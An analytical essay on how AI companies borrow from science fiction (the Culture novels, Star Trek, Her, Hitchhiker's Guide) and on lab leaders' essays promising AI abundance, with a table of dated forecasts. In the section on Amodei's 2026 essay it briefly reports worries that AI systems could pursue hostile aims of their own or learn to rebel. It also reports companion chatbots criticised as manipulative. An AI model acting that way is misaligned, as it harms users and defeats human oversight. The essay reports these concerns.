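Many critics have concluded that the technology industry misreads science fiction. Charles Stross, in a 2023 essay that Boucher and McAvan quote, accuses billionaires of having "mistaken cautionary tales" for a road map. The criticism fits some of their favourite books. Zuckerberg, for example, took the word "metaverse" from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, where the virtual world is a consolation for people whose society has collapsed. The criticism fits the Culture novels less well, because Banks thought of the Culture as a good place, and leaders who hope for something like it have understood him correctly on that point. A fairer criticism is that they want the society he imagined without its politics.

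Ian Campbell, a columnist for a journal of science-fiction research, used to think that the oligarchs were bad readers, but in *Summer 2026* he calls them excellent readers who "understand the message, and disdain it" (Campbell, 2026). He was responding to an article by Ali Rıza Taşkale on the looting of science fiction. Campbell argues that technology magnates take the images they like and deliberately discard the rest. His example is Musk's denial that Banks was a socialist. But Musk could just as easily have said this if he enjoyed the spaceships and never looked at Banks's essay. Campbell needs evidence that Musk knew better, such as an earlier remark describing Banks's politics accurately, and he offers none.

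Boucher and McAvan, whose article appeared in February 2026, focus more on how the novels serve people who cite them. They argue that the industry's leaders expect AI to bring hardship, mainly lost jobs, before it brings abundance, and that a respected picture of the abundance makes the hardship seem worth bearing. This fits the 2026 interview, in which Musk answered questions about income by promising that money would stop mattering. Boucher and McAvan call the novels "ideological readymades", but they do not claim that fiction strictly determines what the industry does.

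Boucher and McAvan's larger claim concerns Special Circumstances, a secret elite that does wrong for the sake of a good future. They suggest that it is the real reason the industry likes Banks, because it licenses people who believe they know better to act without democratic consent. The idea is plausible, but the remarks available to them do not support it. Hassabis talks about living alongside AI, Musk about anarchism and abundance, and Amodei about cooperation. None of them invokes Special Circumstances in these remarks, and Amodei recounts its most famous operation without mentioning that Special Circumstances was involved. Boucher and McAvan rely instead on the name of Musk's family office, Excession. In the novel *Excession*, an alien object of immense power visits the galaxy, judges the Culture and leaves, and they infer that Musk sees himself as a similar superior intellect. He may,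 but people name companies after things in novels for many reasons, including liking how the name sounds.

The critics make mistakes too. Boucher and McAvan write that Amodei considers the Culture's values a winning strategy because the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence. Amodei says these values win because they combine many small moral judgements, and that AI only speeds up the process. Boucher and McAvan also trace the names of two SpaceX landing ships to *Excession*, but both names come from *The Player of Games*. Two literary scholars made these mistakes in a careful article about Banks and his readers, so a busy executive's mistakes about Banks do not prove bad faith.

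### Statements made after the fact

The leaders' statements show that several people who run AI companies know the same novels, remember them warmly and expect the connection to impress listeners. They repeatedly mention abundance and friendly machines, but not the rebellion against corporations.

The leaders' statements are much less useful for showing when an ambition began. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and his best-known tribute to Banks dates from 2018. Amodei wrote his passage three years after he and his colleagues started Anthropic. Someone looking back on a successful career can sincerely remember a novel as its starting point, because the novel now seems to lead there, and forget others that led nowhere. Emails or notes from the labs' first years could provide the kind of evidence for Banks's influence that Goddard's diary provides for Wells's, especially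 if they showed a founder changing a plan because of something in the books.

Such statements also flatter the speaker. Someone who says he is building the Culture presents himself as generous and well read, and his product as the first step towards ending scarcity. The Economist remarked that Musk's decision to be optimistic about AI "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies sell the robots and the software. A lab leader's account of what he learned from the novels would be more credible if he had nothing to gain from it. Campbell thinks Musk's true counterpart in the novels is Joiler Veppers, the ruthless industrialist in *Surface Detail*, who grows rich by renting out computers on which other civilisations run virtual hells.

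## AI products modelled on fictional machines

Product designers usually leave better evidence of what they took from a story than founders who recall a favourite novel, because anyone can compare the finished product with the fictional machine that supposedly inspired it. Some companies borrow only a name, which is easy to replace. Google, for example, codenamed a voice assistant "Majel" after the actress who voiced the computer in *Star Trek*. Other companies borrow a specification, such as a machine that answers any spoken question from anywhere in the room, which engineers can try to meet and fail.

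### The *Star Trek* computer at home

Amazon began developing its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2011 and released it in 2014 inside the Echo, a loudspeaker with microphones and no screen. Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, explained its origin in Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon's Alexa* (2016). Machine learning had improved Amazon's shopping recommendations, so managers asked teams where else they could use it. Amazon's cloud business was also growing fast, and teams were told to assume that they had unlimited storage and that devices no longer had to do their own computing. The Echo team proposed a small device that relied on distant servers for nearly everything. Limp said its "soul" was the wish to "replicate the Star Trek computer", which answered the crew anywhere on the ship.

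By this account, two technical trends made the Echo possible, and Amazon took the idea of what to build from a television programme. The programme first aired in 1966, so it cannot explain why Amazon started work on the Echo in 2011.

Other people at Amazon agree with Limp about the inspiration. In a 2016 interview that the radio station KUOW replayed, Jeff Bezos said the long-term vision was a computer "you could ask anything". Rohit Prasad, who worked on Alexa for a decade, grew up in India looking for a television to watch *Star Trek* on. He told Amazon's own news site that the show's talking computer made him want to build something just like it. They all said this after the Echo had gone on sale. There may be earlier documents, because teams at Amazon start a project by writing the press release for the finished product. An early draft of the Echo's press release that mentioned the *Enterprise*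 would be better evidence than any later interview.

The evidence from Google is better dated, because the Android designer Matias Duarte compared the company's approach to *Star Trek* before it released its assistant, Google Now. "It doesn't have a name, it's just 'Computer,'" he said, according to AppleInsider's *Google prepping 'Majel' Android voice assistant to counter Apple's Siri*. In PhoneArena's *Google wants to build the Star Trek computer*, Amit Singhal, who led Google's search ranking team, said the fictional machine was "the ideal that we're aiming to build" and not just a metaphor. His team made a prototype of the lapel pin that the show's crew use to talk to one another. 9to5Google (2015) reports that Google shelved it after testing.

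The two companies modelled their assistants on the same fictional machine but made opposite decisions about personality. Duarte wanted an assistant with no name or personality, as in the show. Amazon wanted a name that would suggest a persona and also work well as a wake word, the word that makes an Echo start responding. The crew of the *Enterprise* say "Computer", but Business Insider's *Amazon engineers had one good reason and one geeky reason* explains that people say that word too often in ordinary conversation. "Alexa" has an unusual sound and reminded the engineers of the ancient library of Alexandria. As IBTimes UK's *Star Trek fans can wake up and command their Amazon Echo* reported, Amazon later added "computer" as an optional wake word, which pleased fans.

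Voice assistants would almost certainly exist without *Star Trek*. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Google would have had to respond even if its engineers had never watched the show. The show may have mattered more to the Echo's form. Rivals were putting assistants into phones, while Amazon built one that people could talk to across a kitchen without holding a device. This fits Kirby's idea of the diegetic prototype, an invention that works on screen first. But Amazon also had reason to look for a device that didn't need a phone, because its own Fire Phone, begun at about the same time as the Echo, was failing. Limp blamed that failure on a market that other companies already served well.

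Amazon's customers did not get the *Star Trek* computer for many years. In 2016 Limp listed music, taxis, lights and thermostats among the popular uses, along with a feature that recited facts about cats. BBC's *Amazon's race to make Alexa smarter* found that in 2017 the assistant still struggled with anything much beyond the weather and the lights, even though thousands of engineers were working on it. In Axios' *Where Amazon wants to take Alexa* (2021), the company still described Alexa as a first step. Millions of people began holding open-ended conversations with a computer in late 2022, by typing to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Amazon had plenty of money and a clear specification from *Star Trek*, but it lacked large language models good enough to meet that specification, and the programme could not help it build them.

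### *Her* and OpenAI's voice

Sam Altman has said that the film *Her* influenced OpenAI. At an event in September 2023, Salesforce asked him for his favourite film about AI, and he chose *Her*. The Film Stories article *Her* quotes a fuller version of his answer, in which he praised the film for foreseeing that people would use AI by talking to it and added that it "certainly more than a little bit inspired us". That same month, he asked Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the film's AI, Samantha, to become a voice of ChatGPT, but she declined.

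On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, detect emotion and sing. The demonstration used a voice named Sky, which many viewers thought sounded like Johansson, and Altman posted one word on X, "her". Johansson said she was shocked and angry, and that close friends could not tell the voice from her own. Her lawyers demanded that OpenAI explain how it had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May. Altman apologised the next day for communicating badly but denied that the voice was an imitation of Johansson's.

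The casting records support much of his denial. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company put out a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. It recorded the five chosen actors that June and July, and Altman first spoke to Johansson in September. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* draws on documents OpenAI supplied, but its reporters also spoke to casting directors and the agent of the actress who voiced Sky. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. In the actress's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

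These records rule out a clone of Johansson's voice, but not the possibility that somebody liked one finalist because she sounded a little like Samantha. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky's voice with those of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the others were. That leaves roughly a dozen actresses who were at least as close, so a company that wanted a warm, husky female voice could have found one like this by accident.

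Altman's approaches to Johansson are better evidence of what he wanted from the film than the sound of Sky is. He contacted her again on 10 May 2024, three days before the launch. In a statement that Quartz published, she said he thought her voice would help consumers "feel comfortable with the seismic shift concerning humans and AI". He hoped to use the audience's affection for Samantha to make a new technology less frightening. Using fiction to win public support in this way would have worked equally well for a product that engineers had designed without seeing the film.

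Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) that the way OpenAI developed the technology was "not based on the movie or a sci-fi story". She and Altman could both be right, since he was talking about how people would use the machine and she about how it worked. Murati also said that the model's flirtatious manner was a response to users and "not preset". But Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, told The Washington Post that she had worked with a film director on how ChatGPT should respond to people. If a user asked it to be their girlfriend, it was supposed to call itself "a cheerleader not a participant" in romantic matters. This specification contradicted the film, in which Samantha becomes Theodore's lover.

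After the complaint, OpenAI removed one voice but kept the others, the model and the plan to release spoken conversation to subscribers. The resemblance to Johansson was therefore more like branding than a design requirement. The spoken interface was more important, and *Her* was only one of its possible sources, because Amazon and Google had been selling talking assistants for years. A day after OpenAI's demonstration, Google demonstrated Project Astra, a new assistant that also had a female voice but a drier manner. If *Her* influenced the product itself, it most likely did so by making the assistant's manner warmer.

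Chatbots also influenced *Her*. Film Stories notes that Spike Jonze got part of the idea from talking to an early one. Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind 'Her,' Warns of 'Manipulative' AI Chatbot Design* reports that in June 2026 he described feeling uncomfortable when people complimented him on Samantha's "incredible user interface". He considers real chatbots similar to her only on the surface, and called those that pretend to be human manipulative. In the film, Samantha eventually tells Theodore that she has similar romances with hundreds of other people, and then she leaves with the other operating systems. Some GPT-4o users grieved a similar but more ordinary loss when OpenAI cut off access to the model.

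### Companions for lonely people

Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, told New York Magazine, "We wanted to build *Her*," but customers also did a good deal to make the app resemble the film. By Kuyda's account, she first spent years on chatbots that recommended restaurants or forecast the weather, all of which failed. After her best friend died, she fed his text messages into a bot so that she could talk to him again, and many strangers wanted to talk to it too. When Replika launched in 2017, it looked like a therapy app, with an egg for an avatar, but customers almost immediately began using it for sex, and the company added features to suit them.

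By 2020, subscribers to the companion app Replika could use their phones to project their companion into their bedroom, an idea the company took from Joi, the holographic girlfriend in the film *Blade Runner 2049*. Together with voice calls and romantic relationship settings, these projections brought in $35 million in a year. About 5% of the app's two million monthly users paid.

Some users got much of the benefit the film had depicted. A woman of 52 told the magazine that her companion had eased her lifelong social anxiety, and that she had since taken up dancing, the violin and hiking. But in February 2023 Replika began censoring sexual conversations, and companions that people had known for years changed overnight. "If she had been real, this would have been murder," one man said. Kuyda said that customers had been taking the product in a direction the company did not necessarily want.

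Character.AI, which lets people talk to thousands of invented characters, is a useful comparison because its co-founder Noam Shazeer explained it without mentioning *Her*. In an interview published by the investment firm a16z, he argued that television already sells people "imaginary friends that don't know you exist", and that billions of lonely people would welcome friends who could reply. His interviewer said that the service's millions of daily users averaged two hours a day on it. If Shazeer's explanation is complete, a large companion business needed only lonely people and a good language model, though the film may have helped the industry explain itself to newcomers.

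Several families sued Character.AI, claiming their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using it. One of the children was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024 after becoming romantically attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company settled multiple lawsuits early in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Attorneys general from 42 states then tried to block a sale of its data. They said the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

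A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the Character.AI platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that existing adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will not receive any under-18s' accounts. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

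*Her* barely shows the company that sells Samantha, and none of the characters worries about who might buy Theodore's conversations. Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* argues that this is the main difference between the film and real AI companions, which come from businesses that profit when people keep talking. That is too sweeping an account of every company's aims, since Kuyda said that Replika judged itself by questionnaires about loneliness. But Replika also charged for romance, and its customers depended on a company that could alter their partners at any time.

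### Neural lace and Grok

In Banks's novels, doctors implant a neural lace in a young person, and it grows into and around the brain. It connects its owner to other people and to the Culture's machines. Elon Musk used the phrase for the kind of brain implant he wanted to develop, and in 2016 he co-founded Neuralink to make one. The Business Standard's *Culture* treats "neural lace" mostly as a catchier name for what engineers call a brain-machine interface.

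A surgical robot inserts the fine electrode threads of Neuralink's implant into the brain, whereas Banks's fictional neural lace grows there. The threads pick up signals that a computer translates into commands. The first patient, a paralysed man who received the device in January 2024, used it to move a cursor and play chess. An earlier project, BrainGate, had let a paralysed man control a cursor by thought two decades before. Implants of this kind would therefore exist without Banks, though Musk might have put less money into them.

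Musk's purpose is harder to separate from the novels. In 2015 he said of advanced AI that "we'll be like a pet slave if we're lucky", and he came to see brain implants as a way for people to keep up with machines. Banks described the humans on a Culture ship as something close to pets, and a neural lace does not make them equal to the Minds. If Musk took the idea for the device from the Culture, he hoped it would help people avoid the status they have in the novels.

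The chatbot Grok takes its name and manner from science fiction. Its name is a verb that Robert Heinlein coined for deep, intuitive understanding, and programmers had used it for decades, as The Conversation points out. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) describes the chatbot as "modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy", Douglas Adams's comic science-fiction story. The company promised wit, a rebellious streak and answers to "spicy questions" that other systems refuse.

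In the announcement, xAI also promises that Grok will "suggest what questions to ask". This seems to be a joke about Deep Thought, another machine in Adams's story, which spends millions of years calculating that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, by which time nobody knows the question. Adams describes the Guide itself, an electronic travel book, as frequently wrong, which makes it a poor model for a reliable source of information, and xAI evidently wanted to copy only its tone.

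The rest of the announcement describes an ordinary language model. xAI trained a prototype with 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then a stronger model, Grok-1. It compared Grok-1 with ChatGPT and other rivals on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Its research plans included better reasoning and longer memory. Grok had access to live posts on X because Musk owned the network. Adams influenced how Grok talked, but Musk would have wanted a rival to ChatGPT in 2023 even if he had never read the book.

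### From an interface to superintelligence

Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, goes further. According to Film Stories, she says that Altman has evoked *Her* throughout OpenAI's history as "the thing that OpenAI should be building". She argues that the company uses popular culture to make its goal concrete because AGI has no agreed definition. This plausibly describes how Altman talks to employees and the public, but it fits the company's early research less well. In its first years, OpenAI trained systems to play the video game *Dota 2* and to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. It did not give ChatGPT a voice until 2023, nearly eight years after the company's founding.

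Altman's own tribute concerns the interface, which can serve almost any ambition. A company can build a talking assistant to sell groceries, or give the same kind of voice to a model that it hopes will one day outthink every human being. Cory Doctorow complained to Nautilus that technologists mistake allegories about AI for "product roadmaps", but these companies copied only parts of the fiction. None of them set out to reproduce the end of *Her*, in which the AI becomes too intelligent for its users and leaves them.

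Amazon's history suggests that a company can draw inspiration from a fictional machine long before it pursues general intelligence. Prasad had admired the *Star Trek* computer since childhood and worked on Alexa from its early years. Amazon put him in charge of a team working on artificial general intelligence only in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown large technology companies what a language model could do.

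## Lab leaders' essays on an abundant future

Customers can find out in minutes whether a voice assistant works like the computer in *Star Trek*. AI leaders' public essays about what their technology will do for the world take much longer to check, because most of the benefits they describe are years away. The essays also promise far more than any product, including an end to most disease and a superintelligent helper for everybody.

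### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the most detailed of the hopeful essays. Amodei begins by explaining why he had said so little about the benefits of AI. He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas the risks depended on what people did, so talking about risks achieved more. He did not want to sound like a propagandist, and he thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for promoting what you already own. He disliked hearing AI leaders talk about their mission like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He also wanted to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, though he draws on the science fiction novel *The Player of Games* near the end. He wrote the essay anyway because he believes people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

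Amodei bases all his forecasts on a definition of powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. Amodei thought such a system could arrive "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. The essay covers the five to ten years after it arrives, so nobody can judge whether his medical forecasts are late until people agree that powerful AI exists.

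To estimate how much powerful AI could do in that time, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. Hiring more pilots does not help an air force that has run out of planes, and extra intelligence likewise helps only until something else runs short. He lists five things that might:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
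- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a superb forecaster could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system.
- **People.** Laws, habits and clinical-trial rules slow the use of inventions that already work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

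Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, such as a new laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

Amodei's central calculation is about biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, and many could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is the main shortage and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in five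 to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

From this he derives a list of likely achievements. Doctors would be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and could probably prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. Cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95% or more, and people might live to 150. He leaves out uploading human minds into computers, a favourite of science fiction, because he thinks it would take longer than ten years.

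The tenfold increase is the weakest step in this argument. Amodei's examples show that exceptional scientists make a large share of the important discoveries, but not that ten times as much talent would produce ten times as many, since existing scientists may have already made the easiest ones. His lifespan forecast also extends the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75. That rise happened largely because fewer children died, and he concedes that slowing ageing is a different task.

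Amodei is less confident about poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions may limit what intelligence can achieve. He guesses that about half of the new health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year across the developing world, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. That rate would be twice the best precedent he cites, the growth of about 10% that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century.

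Amodei writes that annual growth of 20% would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. His starting figure of $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per person was about $13,000 when he wrote, so the claim roughly holds after ten years but not after five. It also requires the 20% to be growth per person. If the whole economy grew by 20% a year while the population grew by 2.5%, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years. Amodei describes this scenario as a goal and "not what happens by default".

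His chapters on politics and work are more tentative. He wants a coalition of democracies to lead in powerful AI, and hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War. He expects people to keep finding meaning in friends, family and difficult projects, even if machines do everything better. He is less sure how they would earn a living. A universal basic income might be part of the answer, or AI systems might run a capitalist economy of their own and give people resources based on what the systems thought worth rewarding.

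Amodei comes closest to the Culture with the idea of an economy in which machines decide what people receive. Elsewhere he disagrees with Banks, who defended economic planning. Amodei doubts that AI could centrally plan a whole economy, and he thinks governments should not hand their economic policy to a machine even if it could.

### Altman and cheap intelligence

Sam Altman had published *The Intelligence Age* a few weeks earlier, on 23 September 2024. It is about a tenth as long, and it spread quickly. The Chinese start-up news site Cyzone reprinted the English text below a ChatGPT translation in a post titled *Sam Altman最新雄文*. Altman writes that everyone will eventually have a team of virtual experts, and that children will have tutors for any subject in any language. He expects "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" to become commonplace,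 and writes that in this future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now".

Unlike Amodei, Altman doesn't try to work out what might slow this down. He argues that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, worked, improved predictably with scale, and attracted more and more resources. "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems," he writes. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) objected that AI at the time still made things up and was expensive to build and run.

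Altman thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days (!)" but could take longer. Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is nearly fourteen. Counted from the essay's date, that range runs from March 2030 to June 2038.

Altman also warns in the essay that without enough chips and energy, AI will become a scarce resource that countries fight over and that mostly serves the rich. This warning matters to OpenAI's finances because, if he is right, anyone who wants the benefits of AI to reach everybody should want much more spending on data centres.

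In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He said that systems capable of original insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. By 2035, he suggested, people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He was also more worried about work than in 2024, when he had written that most jobs would change more slowly than people thought. He now expected "whole classes of jobs going away", with enough new wealth to pay for policies that would once have been unthinkable.

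"The singularity" was once mostly a science-fiction term, as Fortune (2026) notes, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise it with a 2005 book predicting human-level AI around 2029. Altman makes the idea sound much less strange by describing a gradual change in which people still love their families and swim in lakes, and each new wonder soon becomes routine.

In the 2025 essay, Altman writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". Lewis Strauss used the same phrase for nuclear electricity, and the power companies' objection to it also applies to AI. Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which would cost about five thousandths of a cent at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, but users or investors also have to pay for the chips, buildings and research.

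Altman's answer, which Strauss lacked, is to have robots do the building. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mining the materials, driving the trucks and running the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. The cost of intelligence should then fall towards the cost of electricity. His promise of cheap intelligence therefore depends on robots far more capable than the ones he expected in 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 he repeated the slogan alongside plans for data centres that each draw a gigawatt or more of power. He also said that by late 2028 data centres might contain more intellectual capacity than the rest of the world.

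### A superintelligence for everyone

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter that Mark Zuckerberg published on 30 July 2025, puts less weight on abundance. Zuckerberg argues that abundance will matter less to people than having their own superintelligence to help them pursue their goals, make things and be better friends. By contrast, he says, unnamed rivals want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". The letter contains no forecasts about disease or growth. Its most specific prediction is that glasses that see and hear what their wearer does, which Meta sells, will become people's main computing devices.

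A year later Zuckerberg published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he asks who will have access to superintelligence and what they will use it for. He promises everyone free or affordable access, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that paying customers would get their computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Sellers use auctions to ration scarce goods, though an auction might also keep prices low. Zuckerberg seems to expect people to compete for intelligence for some years at least, while Altman hopes it will be too cheap to meter.

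Elon Musk promises more than other lab leaders and gives less detail. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV*, from September 2025, promises "a world of sustainable abundance" through AI, robots and clean energy. Shortly afterward, Musk predicted that humanoid robots would eventually account for 80% of the company's value. Axios' *Musk* (2025) reports that he conceded the plan lacked specifics, and that Tesla's car deliveries were falling at the time. In 2026 he went further and predicted that money would stop mattering within ten years.

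Musk's earlier plans give some idea of how reliable these promises are. In 2016 he said that Tesla owners would earn money by adding their cars to a self-driving fleet. eWeek's *Tesla's 'Master Plan Part IV' Is Short on Specifics* found that owners were still not earning this income nine years later, although Tesla had expanded its battery business and improved its self-driving software. Musk admitted that the 2016 plan was unfinished and said he would complete it in 2026. Electrek was sceptical because it had heard that promise before.

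### Risk and caution in 2026

In January 2026, fifteen months after his hopeful essay, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion about the dangers. He calls his earlier vision "the dream of a civilization that had made it through to adulthood". That vision is still his goal, and he repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI almost word for word. He now asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser would assess them.

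Amodei's adviser would have five worries. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own. If they followed orders, terrorists might use them for destruction, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful geniuses could put huge numbers of people out of work, and rapid change might destabilise society in unforeseen ways. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully, and he still expects "a hugely better world on the other side".

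He also changed his mind about AI that improves AI. In a 2024 footnote, he assumed this would probably happen but matter less than people imagined, because the outside world would still limit progress. By 2026, Anthropic's models were writing much of the company's code. He wrote that the process had already started and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

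Dario Amodei's estimate of the wait for powerful AI hardly changed between October 2024 and January 2026, so his earliest date moved back. In October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* named 2026 as the earliest year. In January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", but that would now mean 2027 or 2028.

Amodei again criticises people for sounding like "religion or science fiction", this time those who warn of certain doom. Yet he opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* and names his first chapter after a line the computer says to an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His list of risks doesn't depend on either film, but he does worry that AI models could learn to rebel from stories about rebellious machines.

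OpenAI's leaders also became more cautious. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the company is entering its third phase, after first doing research and then becoming a product company. It now wants to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy to use. Their three goals are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy, and give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

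In October 2025 OpenAI said it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Altman and Pachocki now expect AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by then, alongside human researchers. They also call for an international organisation that could slow the development of the most capable AI when safety work needs time to catch up.

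They compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it gave people light, water pumps and refrigerators and later helped them live longer. The history of rural electricity supports their point that wide access matters, but gives less support to the idea that companies will provide it. Private utilities found most farms too expensive to connect, and only about one American farm in ten had power from the grid by the mid-1930s. Most of the others got it after the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives.

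### Promises with dates

Most of the essays' promises have no deadline. The table gives the main ones that do, and their status on 5 December 2026.

| Who and when | Promise | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2016 | Tesla owners earn income from a self-driving fleet | 2026, by his later estimate for finishing the plan | No such income by September 2025, according to eWeek |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could arrive | 2026 at the earliest | Partly. AI proves major theorems and does a day's programming alone, but does not beat top experts in most fields |
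| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" | 2026 | Yes. AI has proved long-standing mathematical conjectures |
| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that may do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Date still ahead |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A fully autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 | Date still ahead, but OpenAI softened the goal in June 2026 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence may arrive "in a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2038 | Date still ahead |
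| Altman, June 2025 | "Wildly abundant" intelligence and energy | The 2030s | Date still ahead |
| Musk, July 2026 | Money will no longer matter | 2036 | Date still ahead |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | The clock has not clearly started |

Altman's forecast for 2026 came true, which counts against critics who dismissed the essays as empty hype. But that forecast was about what AI can do. The promises about how people will live are mostly for the 2030s or depend on an earlier breakthrough. Musk's promise of income for car owners, which should have been the easiest of these to check by now, was late. A lab can be right about its models and wrong about how soon they will make anyone richer or healthier, because that also requires hospitals, employers and governments to change.

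### Barkett's four moves

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), the study that applies the idea of a vanguard vision to AI, compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how word choices and omissions support someone's authority. Barkett chose two essays of the same type, published within weeks of each other by the heads of competing companies, and analyzed each one before looking for what they share. Altman's essay is short and prophetic and Amodei's is long and hedged, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

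Barkett calls the first "self-exemption", in which a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei is a fair example, because he complains about leaders who talk like prophets and then forecasts a doubled human lifespan. Barkett's example from Altman's essay is much weaker. Altman warns that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", which admits risk, but he never says that he dislikes prophecy.

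Barkett uses "teleological naturalization" to mean presenting AGI as the next step in history, so that nobody seems to have chosen it. Altman, for example, traces a path from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age. Barkett also argues that Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" hides the decisions and money behind the technology, but in the next sentence Altman adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Amodei calls the basic development of AI seemingly inevitable and says it will hasten humanity's progress towards democracy. However, he also says that the triumph of democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", which is hard to read as a claim that democracy is destined to win.

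In "qualified acknowledgment", a writer admits a problem and then absorbs it into an optimistic story. Altman's answer to job losses, that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, is a good example because the prosperity of later generations doesn't show what happened to the lamplighters. Amodei's five limits do affect his forecasts, since they are his reason for rejecting a century of progress in one year, but Barkett thinks they are another example of qualified acknowledgment and have no real effect. The boldest figure Amodei considers is 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, or 100 to 200 times the normal speed, whereas Barkett says his estimates run from 10 to 1,000 times.

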